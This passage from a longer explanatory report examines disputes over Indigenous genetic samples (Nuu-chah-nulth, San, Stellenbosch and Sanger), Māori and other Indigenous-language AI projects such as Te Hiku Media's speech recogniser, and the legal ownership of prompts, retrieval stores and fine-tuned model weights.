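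That result was hardly insulting, since archaeologists could document little more than 4,000 years of Nuu-chah-nulth life on the coast. Donors still objected, because they had given blood to help people with arthritis. One of them, Larry Baird, told Wiwchar (2004) that Ward had published more than 200 papers by carrying their blood around. That figure is probably too high, since Ward put his total publications at 150 to 200, with only a small number about the Nuu-chah-nulth.

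In Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Ward Responds*, Ward apologised for not telling people about the other studies but argued that they were relevant to arthritis. Tests of mitochondrial DNA, which did not exist for this purpose when he took the samples, had shown that the Nuu-chah-nulth were genetically diverse, so it was unlikely that their numbers had once collapsed and left a rare arthritis gene common among the survivors. This is a fair argument for leaving some room in a consent form, because nobody can list methods that do not exist yet, but it does not explain why Ward never wrote to the donors.

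Ward also pointed out that the original form let anyone withdraw and have their samples destroyed. When asked how people could do that if they did not know where he or the blood was, he accepted that this was his fault. He offered to destroy the material, send it to another repository or keep it.

He died in February 2003 before the samples had moved. Laura Arbour, a UBC geneticist, heard from a colleague who feared Oxford might claim or destroy them, and contacted the tribal council's staff. That July the council voted to create a research ethics committee and gave it the job of arranging the return. Hundreds of vials of serum and nine boxes of documents reached UBC in January 2004. In *DNA on loan*, Arbour and Cook (2006) used the case to argue that researchers only borrow DNA, for the purpose its donor agreed to.

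The blood then sat in storage for nine years. John Armstrong, the family doctor in the village of Ahousaht, had hoped that researchers would use it to resume the arthritis research. According to Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Blood taken for research destroyed*, Baird instead took what was left to the hospital in Port Alberni on 17 July 2013, and a waste company disposed of it. He explained that by Nuu-chah-nulth custom people do not leave this world without all their parts. The choice belonged to the people who had given the blood, although a supporter of open science could reasonably regret losing the chance to learn more from those vials. New volunteers could still take part in a new study.

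### The San and the 2010 genomes

In February 2010 the journal *Nature* published a study of the genomes of Archbishop Desmond Tutu and four San men from Namibia. About 100,000 San live in at least five countries of southern Africa, and geneticists seek them out because their lineages are very old. The team collected the DNA for the study it published, rather than reusing existing samples as in the Havasupai research, but it did not ask any San organisation for permission.

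San leaders also objected to a supplementary document that described a "feeling of inferiority" attached to being San and asserted that many San women tried to raise their status by marrying Bantu men. These claims could not have come from genome data, and the four men could not have consented to them on behalf of San women.

The researchers had followed the ordinary rules. The Scientist's *San People Write Ethical Code for Research* reports that each man gave verbal consent and that the Namibian government and ethics committees at universities in Australia, South Africa and the United States approved the work. The researchers recorded the consents on video but refused to give San leaders any details of the process. Vanessa Hayes, one of the researchers, argued that DNA directly concerns the person it comes from, so each individual has the right to decide whether to take part.

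This argument is partly right. If an elected council could veto an adult's decision to have his own genome sequenced, he would lose a freedom that other people take for granted, perhaps because of a quarrel with the council. But the argument works only for information about him. His genome also reveals things about his relatives, and the supplement made claims about an entire people. The team could have respected each man's choice to give a sample and still shown San leaders the draft.

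No settlement followed. San leaders held workshops in 2014 and 2016 and launched their own rules in Cape Town in March 2017. Under the South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017), researchers should show respect "not only for individuals but also for the community". They should also let San people contribute at every stage, so that San people can explain sensitivities outsiders do not know about. The code's only penalty is that San communities can refuse to work with researchers who ignore it.

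The San code also has limited reach. Leaders of three San groups representing around 8,000 people in South Africa drafted it, according to Scientific American. The South African San Council receives applications, but according to the TRUST Code's *San Code of Research Ethics*, it cannot approve work outside South Africa. The four men in the study that prompted the code lived in Namibia, so the council could not have ruled on that study.

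### African samples at the Wellcome Sanger Institute

In October 2019 *The Times* of London published whistleblowers' allegations against the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a large genetics centre near Cambridge. The institute had allegedly used hundreds of African DNA samples, some from the Nama people of southern Africa, to develop a commercial product without the donors' consent. Stellenbosch University in South Africa had supplied some of the samples.

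How they got to Cambridge is in dispute. Malherbe and Harriman, in *When Research Collaboration and Equitable Partnerships Go Wrong*, trace three steps:

1. Stellenbosch sent the material to a US university under an agreement that barred any transfer to others without its written consent.
2. The material moved to a second US university without that consent.
3. It went on to the Sanger Institute, again without the required approvals.

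Singh and Moodley (2021), in *Stakeholder perspectives on the ethico-legal dimensions of biobanking in South Africa*, describe the transfer to Sanger as part of the agreement. In their account, the trouble began when the institute allegedly shared the samples with another party to make gene chips, devices for rapid genetic testing. Malherbe and Moodley thus disagreed about where the breach had occurred, even though both worked at Stellenbosch University.

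The Wellcome Sanger Institute rejects the allegations in *Sanger Institute refutes allegations of misuse of African DNA data*. It attributes the dispute to one employee's commercial proposal, which it did not pursue, and maintains that it sold no product and earned nothing. It cites two reviews. A barrister's inquiry rejected a claim of wrongful commercial exploitation, according to the institute's *Result of independent investigation into whistleblowing allegations released* (2018). Intellectual property lawyers later found no breach of contract. These findings deserve weight, but a contract between institutions is separate from a donor's consent, so the institute could have kept to every contract it signed and still have considered a use that the donors had not accepted.

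In March 2019, Stellenbosch demanded that Sanger return the samples and data. By Malherbe and Harriman's account, Sanger had offered to discuss sharing the benefits, but only after the whistleblowers came forward. Stellenbosch refused because the donors had agreed only to research, and a share of the proceeds would not have changed that.

Reports from the same week in October disagree about what Sanger had returned. TimesLIVE's *Stellenbosch University demands return of DNA samples* (2019) says the university was still waiting for everything. In Research Professional News' *Stellenbosch in touch with communities involved in Sanger DNA study*, the university's research director says that all remaining samples had come back "to the best of our knowledge" and that the datasets were on their way. She also mentions a written undertaking from Sanger that the commercial activities had stopped, which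 is hard to reconcile with the institute's statement that it never pursued them.

Developers can avoid this problem by checking consent before they build anything, when leaving out a sample is still easy. H3Africa, a genomics research consortium, did this for another gene chip. It chose 350 samples from across Africa for the chip's design, partly according to what the donors had agreed to. It took only samples with unrestricted consent, or with consent to general research that did not rule out profit.

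### Communities that run the checks themselves

The Nuu-chah-nulth ethics committee started with five members and Baird as its chair. It reviews every research proposal involving Nuu-chah-nulth people and sets standards that researchers must meet before they enter the territory, which takes time. In Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Scientists use collaborative research methods in Nuu-chah-nulth COVID study*, a researcher says her team changed its methods because of the Ward affair. The team held 50 meetings, 37 of them in Nuu-chah-nulth communities, and the work took much longer as a result. A project with a large grant can accommodate the extra time, but a graduate student with one year of funding may not be able to.

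Written rules also need people to apply them. The Namibian's *The San people of southern Africa* discusses two academic papers that found problems with the San code and similar instruments. Singh and Moodley interviewed 25 people involved in South African biobanking, such as researchers and members of ethics committees, and at least six did not know the different models of consent. People who handled only stored samples had little contact with donors, and one interviewee complained that colleagues saw just a "colourless liquid".

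Some peoples run the collections themselves rather than only reviewing outsiders' proposals. The First Nations Regional Health Survey came out of the same committee work in Canada as OCAP, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre now runs it, with a board drawn from regional First Nations organisations. First Nations therefore decide which questions go in the survey and who sees the answers. In the United States, Indigenous scientists lead the Native BioData Consortium, a nonprofit biobank on the Cheyenne River Sioux reservation in South Dakota. A tribe that stores samples there can find out where they are without going to court.

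The National Centre for Indigenous Genomics, part of the Australian National University, looks after blood that researchers collected from Aboriginal communities decades ago. Its board has an Indigenous majority, and staff go back to the communities to ask what should happen to the samples. This arrangement would not meet OCAP's possession principle, because the university holds the samples. Communities don't have to pay for freezers and laboratory staff, but they depend on the university to continue its funding. For a community that cannot afford its own servers, a similar board with real power over a university's adapter may be the most realistic option.

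### What came back and what did not

All four disputes began after researchers had already drawn information from the samples, and this limited what anyone could recover.

| Dispute | What the community or its partner recovered | What stayed out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Havasupai | The remaining blood; also the study data, according to Phoenix New Times | The dissertations and papers, and any samples that laboratories had already lost or destroyed |
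| Nuu-chah-nulth | Hundreds of vials of serum and nine boxes of documents | The published papers, genetic data in the public database GenBank, and perhaps samples in other laboratories |
| San | No samples or data; San leaders gained a code for later research | The details of the consent process, the published genomes and the supplement |
| Stellenbosch and Sanger | The remaining samples, as far as the university knew, with the datasets to follow | Any assurance that no other copy of the data existed |

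A dataset can be "on its way back" only in a loose sense, because the sender of a file keeps the original. Researchers around the world were still using the Nuu-chah-nulth data from GenBank in 2000, and destroying the last vials in 2013 could not retrieve their copies.

### What carries over to models

The GenBank record is a better comparison for an adapter than blood is. A laboratory can return blood, but anyone can copy a file of weights without trace. The record and the adapter are both information that researchers derived from something a community gave them, and both remain useful after the original is returned. If the university in the invented example returned all 500 interviews but kept the adapter, the archive would be roughly where the Nuu-chah-nulth were in 2004, when their blood samples had been returned but the derived data was still in use elsewhere.

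An agreement should therefore name the derived material. The Havasupai and ASU did this when they set up their investigation, which covered the samples "or their derivatives". For the archive, the list would include the embeddings, the adapter, any merged copy of the model and text generated for further training. Relying on a general word is risky. Malherbe and Harriman point out that South African law treats extracted DNA as human tissue and US law does not, so the same tube of DNA changed legal status when it crossed the Atlantic. "Data" could cause the same problem if only one side thinks it includes weights.

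Changes of job were a weak point in two of the disputes. Ward took the blood with him from Vancouver to Utah and on to Oxford, and Malherbe and Harriman blame the US partner for failing to uphold the agreement when a researcher left. An adapter is easier to take than 883 vials of blood, because an engineer could leave with a copy while the original stayed on the server. The university should keep a register of every copy and who holds it, and require departing staff to hand theirs over. A register will not stop a dishonest engineer, but it would have told the Nuu-chah-nulth donors where their blood was, which they spent years asking. Without a register, a right to withdraw, like the one on Ward's form, has little practical value.

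The Havasupai form shows the risk of stating a purpose broadly. A consent form for "language research and related activities" might seem harmless to a speaker who has a dictionary in mind, but a university could later cite it to justify a commercial chatbot. Very narrow consent can prevent useful retraining. If a much better base model comes out, the archive may want to train a new adapter on it, but 40 of the interviews have speakers who can no longer give permission. A consent form could sensibly allow retraining for the same purpose and require fresh consent for a new one. That rule would have permitted Ward's mitochondrial tests if they really were about arthritis, but not a separate study of the peopling of the Americas.

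H3Africa's approach applies here almost unchanged. The archive can sort its interviews by what the speakers agreed to and leave out the 60 restricted ones before training starts, which is far easier than removing them afterwards.

Physical return is the hardest part of these precedents to apply to a model adapter. When Baird handed over the box in Port Alberni, he could tell the committee that the matter was concluded. A university can delete its copy of an adapter and sign a statement saying so, but nobody can check that no other copy exists. Using an adapter also doesn't deplete it, as laboratory use depletes a blood sample.

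A model can be easier to withdraw than a published paper. The Havasupai cannot recall a dissertation from every library that holds it, but an operator can switch off an adapter that has only ever run on one server and that nobody has downloaded. The adapter will then produce no more answers, although people will keep the ones they already have. A community that wants this option has to secure it before release, by keeping the file on a machine that it controls or can order someone to shut down.

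## What has happened when Indigenous languages were built into AI models?

Māori organisations have trained AI models on their own language, and American companies have trained models on it without asking them. Because the language is the same, New Zealand offers the clearest comparison of what each approach gave speakers. Most of these models are either speech recognisers, which turn recordings into text, or synthetic voices, which turn text into speech. Each is a file of weights trained on people's recordings, so it raises the same questions as the adapter in the invented archive.

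### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media is a radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, that represents five iwi (tribes). It opened in 1990, after claims to the Waitangi Tribunal and court cases forced the government to recognise Māori language rights in broadcasting, as Harley recounts in *Teaching the machines to speak* (2025). In 2013 local elders resolved to nurture the Māori spoken in the region and use new technology to keep it alive. By 2017 the station had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive.

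Before software could do the transcribing, it had to learn from recordings paired with the exact words spoken. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Te Hiku began by asking elders to read phrases aloud. It soon needed far more voices, including children and people who had learned Māori as a second language, so in 2018 it ran a public campaign. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing over 300 hours of speech, or about seven minutes per person. They gave their recordings under a guardianship licence that allows only uses that benefit Māori.

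Te Hiku trained its first recogniser on these recordings with DeepSpeech, free software from Mozilla. An abstract for a talk at the University of Cambridge gives its word error rate as 14%. The definition is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words the speaker actually said. A recogniser that gets one word wrong and drops another in a ten-word sentence scores 20%. Because extra words count, a very bad recogniser can score above 100%.

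The current model handles both Māori and New Zealand English, since many speakers switch between them within a sentence. Te Hiku staff trained it from scratch, partly on archive audio that one person had transcribed and a senior language expert had checked. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, reports that the model has 120 million weights, compared with 1,550 million for the largest versions of OpenAI's Whisper. IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) reports 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech. On a test that Te Hiku designed, the error rate fell from 27% to 10%.

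That test shows what a community can do when it controls a model. It gives priority to four speakers born before 1930, who learned Māori at home with little influence from English. As the recogniser became more accurate on these voices, it became slightly less accurate on younger first-language speakers and on bilingual speech. Duncan and colleagues accepted this loss because their community wanted above all to restore the older sound. They also expect younger speakers and learners to be the main users of such tools, so a company trying to satisfy the most customers would probably have chosen differently.

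The recogniser also got worse on FLEURS, the public test that OpenAI and others use for Māori. FLEURS consists of recordings of people reading Wikipedia sentences translated into Māori. Duncan and colleagues heard only four speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation, and found beginners' mistakes in the grammar. The translator had described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight. Te Hiku's test has 37 speakers and about three times as many different words. But Te Hiku keeps its test private, so outsiders cannot check the 10% figure.

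Te Hiku has refused to sell its recordings or give them to technology companies. Mahelona of Te Hiku argued in a 2022 talk, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, that companies would profit from the data while Māori had "the privilege of being 'saved.'" In the slides, Mahelona compared putting recordings into Common Voice, Mozilla's public speech collection, with putting Indigenous artefacts into museums in the 18th century.

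Outsiders can still use the recogniser. nzilbb's *Papa Reo*, a program for language researchers, sends recordings to Te Hiku's service, which requires an access token. Te Hiku can therefore refuse or cut off users, and it doesn't have to hand over the weights. The Pulitzer Center reports that Te Hiku keeps its computer on a rack in Kaitāia.

Te Hiku relied on software that Mozilla and NVIDIA gave away but does not give away its own data, as supporters of open access can point out. According to the Cambridge abstract, open source is valuable, but colonisation has left Indigenous peoples less able to use it. A simpler answer is that Mozilla's staff and volunteers wrote their code to be shared, while 2,500 people lent Te Hiku their voices on a condition. Releasing the recordings for unrestricted use would break that condition.

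Te Hiku's work now depends more on the state than on technology companies. Scoop reported that it won $13 million from the government in 2019 for Papa Reo, a platform meant to help other small languages such as Hawaiian and Samoan. The money covers seven years from 2020, according to the public broadcaster RNZ. RNZ has also agreed to supply old Māori radio recordings for the tools. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told a conference in late 2025 that he wanted a network of small computing centres owned by Indigenous communities. The Spinoff's *New details emerge of Te Māngai Pāho's vision for Māori news* reports that a few months later, the Māori radio network he chairs considered going to court before the 2026 budget over a possible loss of funding for iwi stations.

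### The Waikato-Maniapoto voice

Te Hiku also made a synthetic voice, but it speaks a northern dialect. The University of Waikato's *A new reo Maori AI Voice*, a student project outline, raises the question of what would happen if the iwi of Waikato or Maniapoto wanted their own. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the university who comes from the region, and Kingsley Eng, then a master's student, set out to build one.

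They recorded Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher. She first read passages from books, which gave 4.5 hours of speech, and then a list of sentences and rare words compiled by Keegan's brother Peter, a linguist. After cleaning the recordings, they had 7 hours and 45 minutes of speech. Developers usually recommend hundreds of hours for a synthetic voice.

Vowel length was one difficulty. *Keke* is a cake, *kēkē* an armpit and *kekē* a creak, so getting a vowel's length wrong can produce a different word. Eng got much better results by first converting the text into phonemes, the separate sounds of the language, than by giving the model plain letters. The team adapted the conversion rules from a free program's trial set for Māori. Eng chose Piper from three free model designs. It can run offline on a local machine.

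The voice's word error rate was 6.78%, which IEEE Spectrum describes as good by industry standards. The team also asked 68 fluent speakers to tell recordings of Katipa from the synthetic voice. They were right 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If listeners guessed only when they could not tell, they could tell in about 30% of cases and guessed correctly in half of the other 70%. Some of the listeners were Katipa's relatives, so strangers might have done worse.

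Google paid for much of this. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) says the company emailed Keegan to offer money he had not applied for, and he wondered if it was a hoax. The amount is confidential but "substantial", and Google attached no conditions and claimed no share in the result. The money allowed Keegan to employ Eng and pay Katipa fairly. Keegan was grateful but still thinks Māori have to build their own tools, because no company will look after thousands of small languages. The gift shows that a company can support this kind of work without getting the data, but communities cannot rely on unsolicited offers.

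Keegan says the synthetic voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property law, but to the collective from a Māori perspective. He has not released it publicly and wants guardianship to pass to Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, the three iwi Katipa belongs to. A public release would let strangers type any text and hear it spoken in her voice.

This caution has taken time. In September 2025 the university expected the voice to be ready within a couple of months. The following February it was still in testing, according to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led 'sovereign AI'*. In May 2026 it was ready for use, but Keegan was still in talks with the iwi. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, has donated a year of hosting and computing power. An iwi that accepts guardianship will therefore soon need to find funding or another donor to keep the voice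 running.

### Whisper

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a model trained on 680,000 hours of web audio, some of it in Māori. Te Hiku staff responded with *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Their main questions, which Willison (2023) quotes, were where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make a derived work and release it openly. The last question concerns the finished model as well as the recordings.

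OpenAI's stated aim for Whisper was to provide a free foundation for useful applications and further research, which is a reasonable case for openness. A school with no money and no connection to Te Hiku can run Whisper on its own computer without sending anyone its recordings. Even the University of Waikato's report on Māori language models lists Whisper among the group's tools for transcribing audio. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on Whisper, also argues that collecting more audio in rarer languages would make the model better at them. But this argument treats missing recordings as a shortage to fix and doesn't allow for speakers who have chosen to keep theirs private.

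The early benefit to Māori speakers was modest. The best version of Whisper in that paper had a word error rate of 38.5% for Māori on FLEURS, compared with 4.2% for English, so a Māori transcript would take a good deal of correcting.

### Meta's speech models

The complaint against Meta is more specific because critics can name the source of the recordings. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (First Peoples' Cultural Council, Endangered Languages Project and Pine, 2026) describes how Meta built synthetic voices for four Indigenous languages in Canada. The council, a public body in British Columbia, helps First Nations revive their languages, and Mahelona of Te Hiku contributed to the document.

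The council says Meta scraped the recordings from Faith Comes By Hearing, an organisation that distributes audio Bibles, in apparent breach of the organisation's terms of use. It says Meta then released the models without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used. It adds that a paper by Meta employees reported no prior consultation with Indigenous communities or speakers. The council wants companies to get consent before development and again before release.

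Meta presented the models in 2023 as a way to let people get information and use devices in their own languages, and to help languages at risk of disappearing. The fact that the readers had recorded scripture for wide distribution does not justify building a voice that can read out an advertisement, for much the same reason that giving blood for diabetes research did not cover studies of ancient migration. A defender of Meta could say that the readers wanted as many people as possible to hear their language, but that would only justify sharing the recordings more widely. The council reports that communities fear people will imitate their members' voices, especially those of the dead.

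The council lists ten questions for technology companies, including how they respond when a community objects to a model. It does not record any answer from Meta.

### The Lakota Language Consortium

An organisation can also gain control of a language's recordings after working with its speakers for years. The Lakota Language Consortium, a nonprofit co-founded by two men who are not Lakota, recorded elders and used the material in a dictionary and textbooks for a language with few fluent speakers left. NBC News reported in 2022 that Ray Taken Alive, a Lakota teacher on the Standing Rock reservation, asked for copies of the material, which included recordings of his grandmother, and learned that the consortium had copyrighted it. The tribe's schools were buying textbooks based partly on recordings of its elders.

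The consortium said it owned the materials it had produced, not the language. That distinction is valid up to a point, since anyone may still speak Lakota or write another dictionary. Compiling a dictionary also takes years of skilled work, and sales can pay for the next edition. But a competitor could not simply start over, because elders who have died cannot be recorded again. In spring 2022 the Standing Rock tribal council banned the consortium from the reservation, but the ban did not transfer the copyright.

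The dispute is relevant to how a community should prepare for an AI model, although none was involved. A developer needs clean recordings with transcripts, and one who wanted these would have approached the copyright holder. In the invented example, the archive should therefore settle who holds the rights in the interviews before anyone discusses an adapter.

### Text models for Māori and Inuktitut

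Newer projects adapt models that write. Microsoft researchers did this for Māori in *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), starting from Google's open-weight Gemma 3. They first continued the model's training on 745 million tokens, in equal parts Māori text from the web, English text, and English text that software had translated into Māori. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers, many of them also translated, and merged the result with Google's own chat version:

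M = G + α(C − G) + β(E − G)

G stands for the weights of the original Gemma, C for those of Google's chat version, and E for those of the version trained on Māori. The researchers subtract G from C and from E to isolate what each round of training changed, then add both changes back to G, scaled by α and β respectively. If β is zero, the Māori training has no effect on the merged model.

The method worked well by the researchers' measures. The 12-billion-parameter version averaged about 52% across Māori tests, compared with 43% for Google's chat model of the same size and 46% for a Google chat model more than twice as large. Its score for translating English into Māori roughly doubled. Microsoft released the models for anyone to use, which gave Māori speakers a free writing tool that fits on a single good graphics card.

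However, about half of the Māori text was translated from English, and a language model had rewritten the rest to make it clearer. Software had translated ten of the tests from English, and another model, GPT-5-chat, judged the written answers. A model trained and tested this way could score well while writing Māori that uses English ideas and idioms, which is what Te Hiku's staff disliked about FLEURS. A panel of fluent elders might rank these models quite differently.

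Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, had too little text for this method. Zamir and colleagues regard direct training as infeasible for languages with up to 5 million words in a large collection of web text. They instead built a system that translates Inuktitut questions into English, passes them to an English-language model and translates the answers back into Inuktitut. This raised accuracy by about 14% compared with asking a model directly in Inuktitut.

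Indigenous-led groups are also working on small languages. First Languages AI Reality, a Quebec group led by Michael Running Wolf, is trying to build speech recognisers for Indigenous languages across North America.

| Case | Who held the data | Who held the model | Who could say no | What speakers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku's recogniser | Te Hiku | Te Hiku, which lets others use it through a token | Each volunteer, by not taking part; Te Hiku, for later uses | Transcripts of the archive and a tool tuned to elders' speech |
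| Waikato-Maniapoto voice | The Waikato team | The Waikato team, until the iwi agree to take over | Katipa, before recording; Keegan and the three iwi, before release | A voice in their own dialect, not yet public in May 2026 |
| Whisper | OpenAI | OpenAI, and anyone who downloads it | No Māori body | A free recogniser, poor at Māori when released |
| Meta's voices for four languages in Canada | Faith Comes By Hearing, then Meta | Meta, and anyone who downloads them | The Bible distributor, under its terms; by the council's account, nobody asked the speakers | Free synthetic voices that they had not asked for |
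| Lakota materials | The consortium | No model | Elders, before recording; the consortium, for later uses | A dictionary and textbooks, which schools had to buy |
| Microsoft's Māori models | Public web collections, then Microsoft | Microsoft, and anyone who downloads them | Website owners who kept their text out of the collections | A free writing model |

### What withholding data can still achieve

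The general chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity now all answer fluently in the standard Māori that schools teach, IEEE Spectrum reported in May 2026. Keegan complains that their makers took the data with no input from Māori. Speech tools have improved too. ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription* reports a word error rate of 3.1% for its recogniser on the FLEURS benchmark, about a twelfth of Whisper's in 2022. The recogniser is good enough to sell, though its FLEURS score may be a poor guide to how well it handles an elder's speech.

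Te Hiku's refusal therefore did not keep companies out of the Māori-language market, and a threat to withhold ordinary Māori text would now have little effect. The refusal did stop those companies from getting the elders' recordings, which was valuable in itself. It also left Te Hiku with recorded speech that is hard to find elsewhere.

A community that can no longer bargain with its data may still be able to bargain with its expertise and approval, because companies may still need people who can judge whether the result is right. In 2017 Google took part in a campaign to fix the pronunciation of Māori place names on its maps, but five years later it had not delivered the fix, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Google fails to deliver campaign promise to fix Māori pronunciation* (2022). Jones said at the time that the technical work should have involved Māori with the right expertise. In July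 2026 Google announced better pronunciation after working with Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the Māori Language Commission, as Tukaki reports in *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (2026).

Some Māori never wanted to restrict the language. Taiuru, a Māori writer on technology, argues that no person or iwi owns it, nor do Māori as a whole, and that it will become normal only if everyone uses it everywhere. On this view, a chatbot that helps a teenager write a message in Māori does more good than a perfect speech recogniser that few people can use. The argument is strong for everyday Māori, which needs more users and already has plenty of text online, but much weaker for Katipa's voice or a recording of somebody's grandmother, because learners can use the language without either. Taiuru also warns that automation will hurt licensed interpreters and native speakers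 the most, a harm that community ownership of the software would not prevent.

Communities with much smaller languages still have bargaining power. If the invented archive's 3 million words were all the text in its language, the total would fall below Microsoft's threshold for direct training, and a developer would have few other sources. A recorded Bible can undo this advantage, as happened with the four languages in Canada. And if a community refuses, its speakers go without good tools while bad ones appear anyway. The First Peoples' Cultural Council reports that sellers on Amazon and similar sites have offered AI-generated vocabulary books for Indigenous languages, full of false information and credited to authors who do not exist. A learner with no fluent speaker nearby is unlikely to spot the errors.

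## Who owns a prompt, a retrieval store or a fine-tune in law?

Copyright, database right, trade secrecy, confidence and contract can each give someone control over a model customisation. Copyright is the best known, and it gave the Lakota Language Consortium its hold over recordings of elders. Legislators and judges did not design any of these rules for knowledge that a people holds in common, and the rules mostly favour whoever wrote a text, paid to compile it or kept it secret. If nobody signs an agreement, the university in the invented example could therefore have a stronger legal position than the families whose interviews it used.

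### Copyright in the interviews

Copyright arises automatically and belongs at first to the author of a work. In English law, spoken words gain copyright once somebody records them, so a woman who tells her life story to an interviewer is normally the author of what she says. Whoever arranged the recording has a separate right in the recording. An archive that only looks after the tapes owns neither right. If each of the invented archive's 500 interviews has a different speaker, the rights in the words belong to 460 living people and the heirs of 40 dead ones. The archive could not license those words to the university without the owners' permission.

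These rules suit a memoir better than a traditional story. Someone who repeats an old story closely is not its author, and nobody can name the original author. Even if they could, the copyright would have expired long ago, because in Britain, the EU and Australia it generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Copyright also protects wording, not knowledge. If an elder explains which tides bring eels to a weir, the university cannot freely copy the explanation, but anyone can restate the facts in other words, and those facts may be what the family wanted to protect.

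Supporters of open access have a good reason to keep facts outside copyright. If copyright covered them, one speaker's heirs could stop a cousin from teaching children how to set an eel trap. The drawback is that a company with no connection to the river is also free to use those facts.

### The prompt

A system prompt is a piece of writing, so copyright can protect it if it is long and original enough. If an engineer writes one as part of their job at the university, the university would usually own the copyright. Nobody, including the families who supplied them, owns the individual words in the glossary, and a definition a few words long will rarely qualify for copyright. The selection of 200 entries might qualify as a compilation, but the right would belong to whoever chose them, and it would not stop a competitor from choosing its own 200 words from the same language.

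### The retrieval store

A retrieval store contains full copies of its texts, so the university needs permission or a legal exception to build one. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for scientific research. Authors cannot opt out, and a contract term that forbids such mining is unenforceable. A European university with lawful access to the interviews could therefore analyse them even if every family objected. This research exception does not clearly extend to a public chatbot that quotes the interviews. A separate exception covers everyone else, including companies, but lets rights holders opt out. For a community that wants to prevent mining, refusing access is safer than sharing files under a contract that forbids it.

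The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's highest court concerns this kind of system. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, sued Google because its Gemini chatbot fetched articles and used them in answers. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he asked whether the chatbot got around an effective barrier such as a paywall, and whether the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. He would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such reuse is inherent in its business or if the provider has not taken credible measures against it.

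*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers of freely accessible articles implicitly license chatbots to reuse them. But he thought Like Company's one example probably did not show infringement. The chatbot's summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton gave the dimensions of a pool the article never mentioned. Copyright-style rights therefore give little protection against invented content, although a false story about a people may harm them more than an accurate quotation.

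The opinion concerns a special right for press publishers and does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. A Sámi newspaper in Sweden could claim that right, but an oral archive could not. Still, the reasoning suggests how a court might treat the archive's store. The university would be at risk if an answer retold an interview almost sentence by sentence, but safe if it used only the facts about eels.

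Database right covers the collection as a whole. In the EU, a person or company that invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can stop others for 15 years from extracting a substantial part of it. Britain has a similar right, but the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand do not. The right belongs to whoever took the initiative and the financial risk. That would be the archive if its staff spent years gathering and checking the interviews, but a university that paid for the indexing could claim a right in the store. Money spent on the embeddings may not count as investment. The Court of Justice decided in 2004, in a dispute over horse-racing lists, that money spent on creating data does not count, and computing 10,000 lists of numbers looks more like creating data than collecting it.

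### Are the weights a copy?

For a fine-tune, the main dispute is whether the weights count as a copy of the texts used to train them. If they do, the speakers may be able to stop the university from storing the adapter. If they don't, the speakers can object to the copies made during training and to particular outputs, but not to the adapter itself. English and German courts reached opposite conclusions on this question within a week in November 2025.

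In England the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty withdrew its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. That left a claim about dealing in the finished model. English law restricts importing or distributing an article that the defendant knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the model's weights were such a copy because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

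The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that a model could in principle be an article but ruled on 4 November 2025 that this one was not an infringing copy. In a passage reproduced by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), she called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned during training. She nevertheless gave Getty permission to appeal, describing the point in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* as new, important and one on which reasonable lawyers could differ. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026. It does not appear to have ruled by 5 December.

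In Munich, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine German authors. ChatGPT had repeated large parts of the lyrics in reply to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). On 11 November 2025 the court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by storing the lyrics in the weights and by reproducing them in answers. It also ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to the summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that the ruling against OpenAI is under appeal.

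The courts disagreed partly because they had different evidence. GEMA showed that the model could reproduce lyrics, whereas Smith found that the model in her case stored none of Getty's pictures. But the Munich judges also took a wider view of what counts as a copy, as a second GEMA case made clear.

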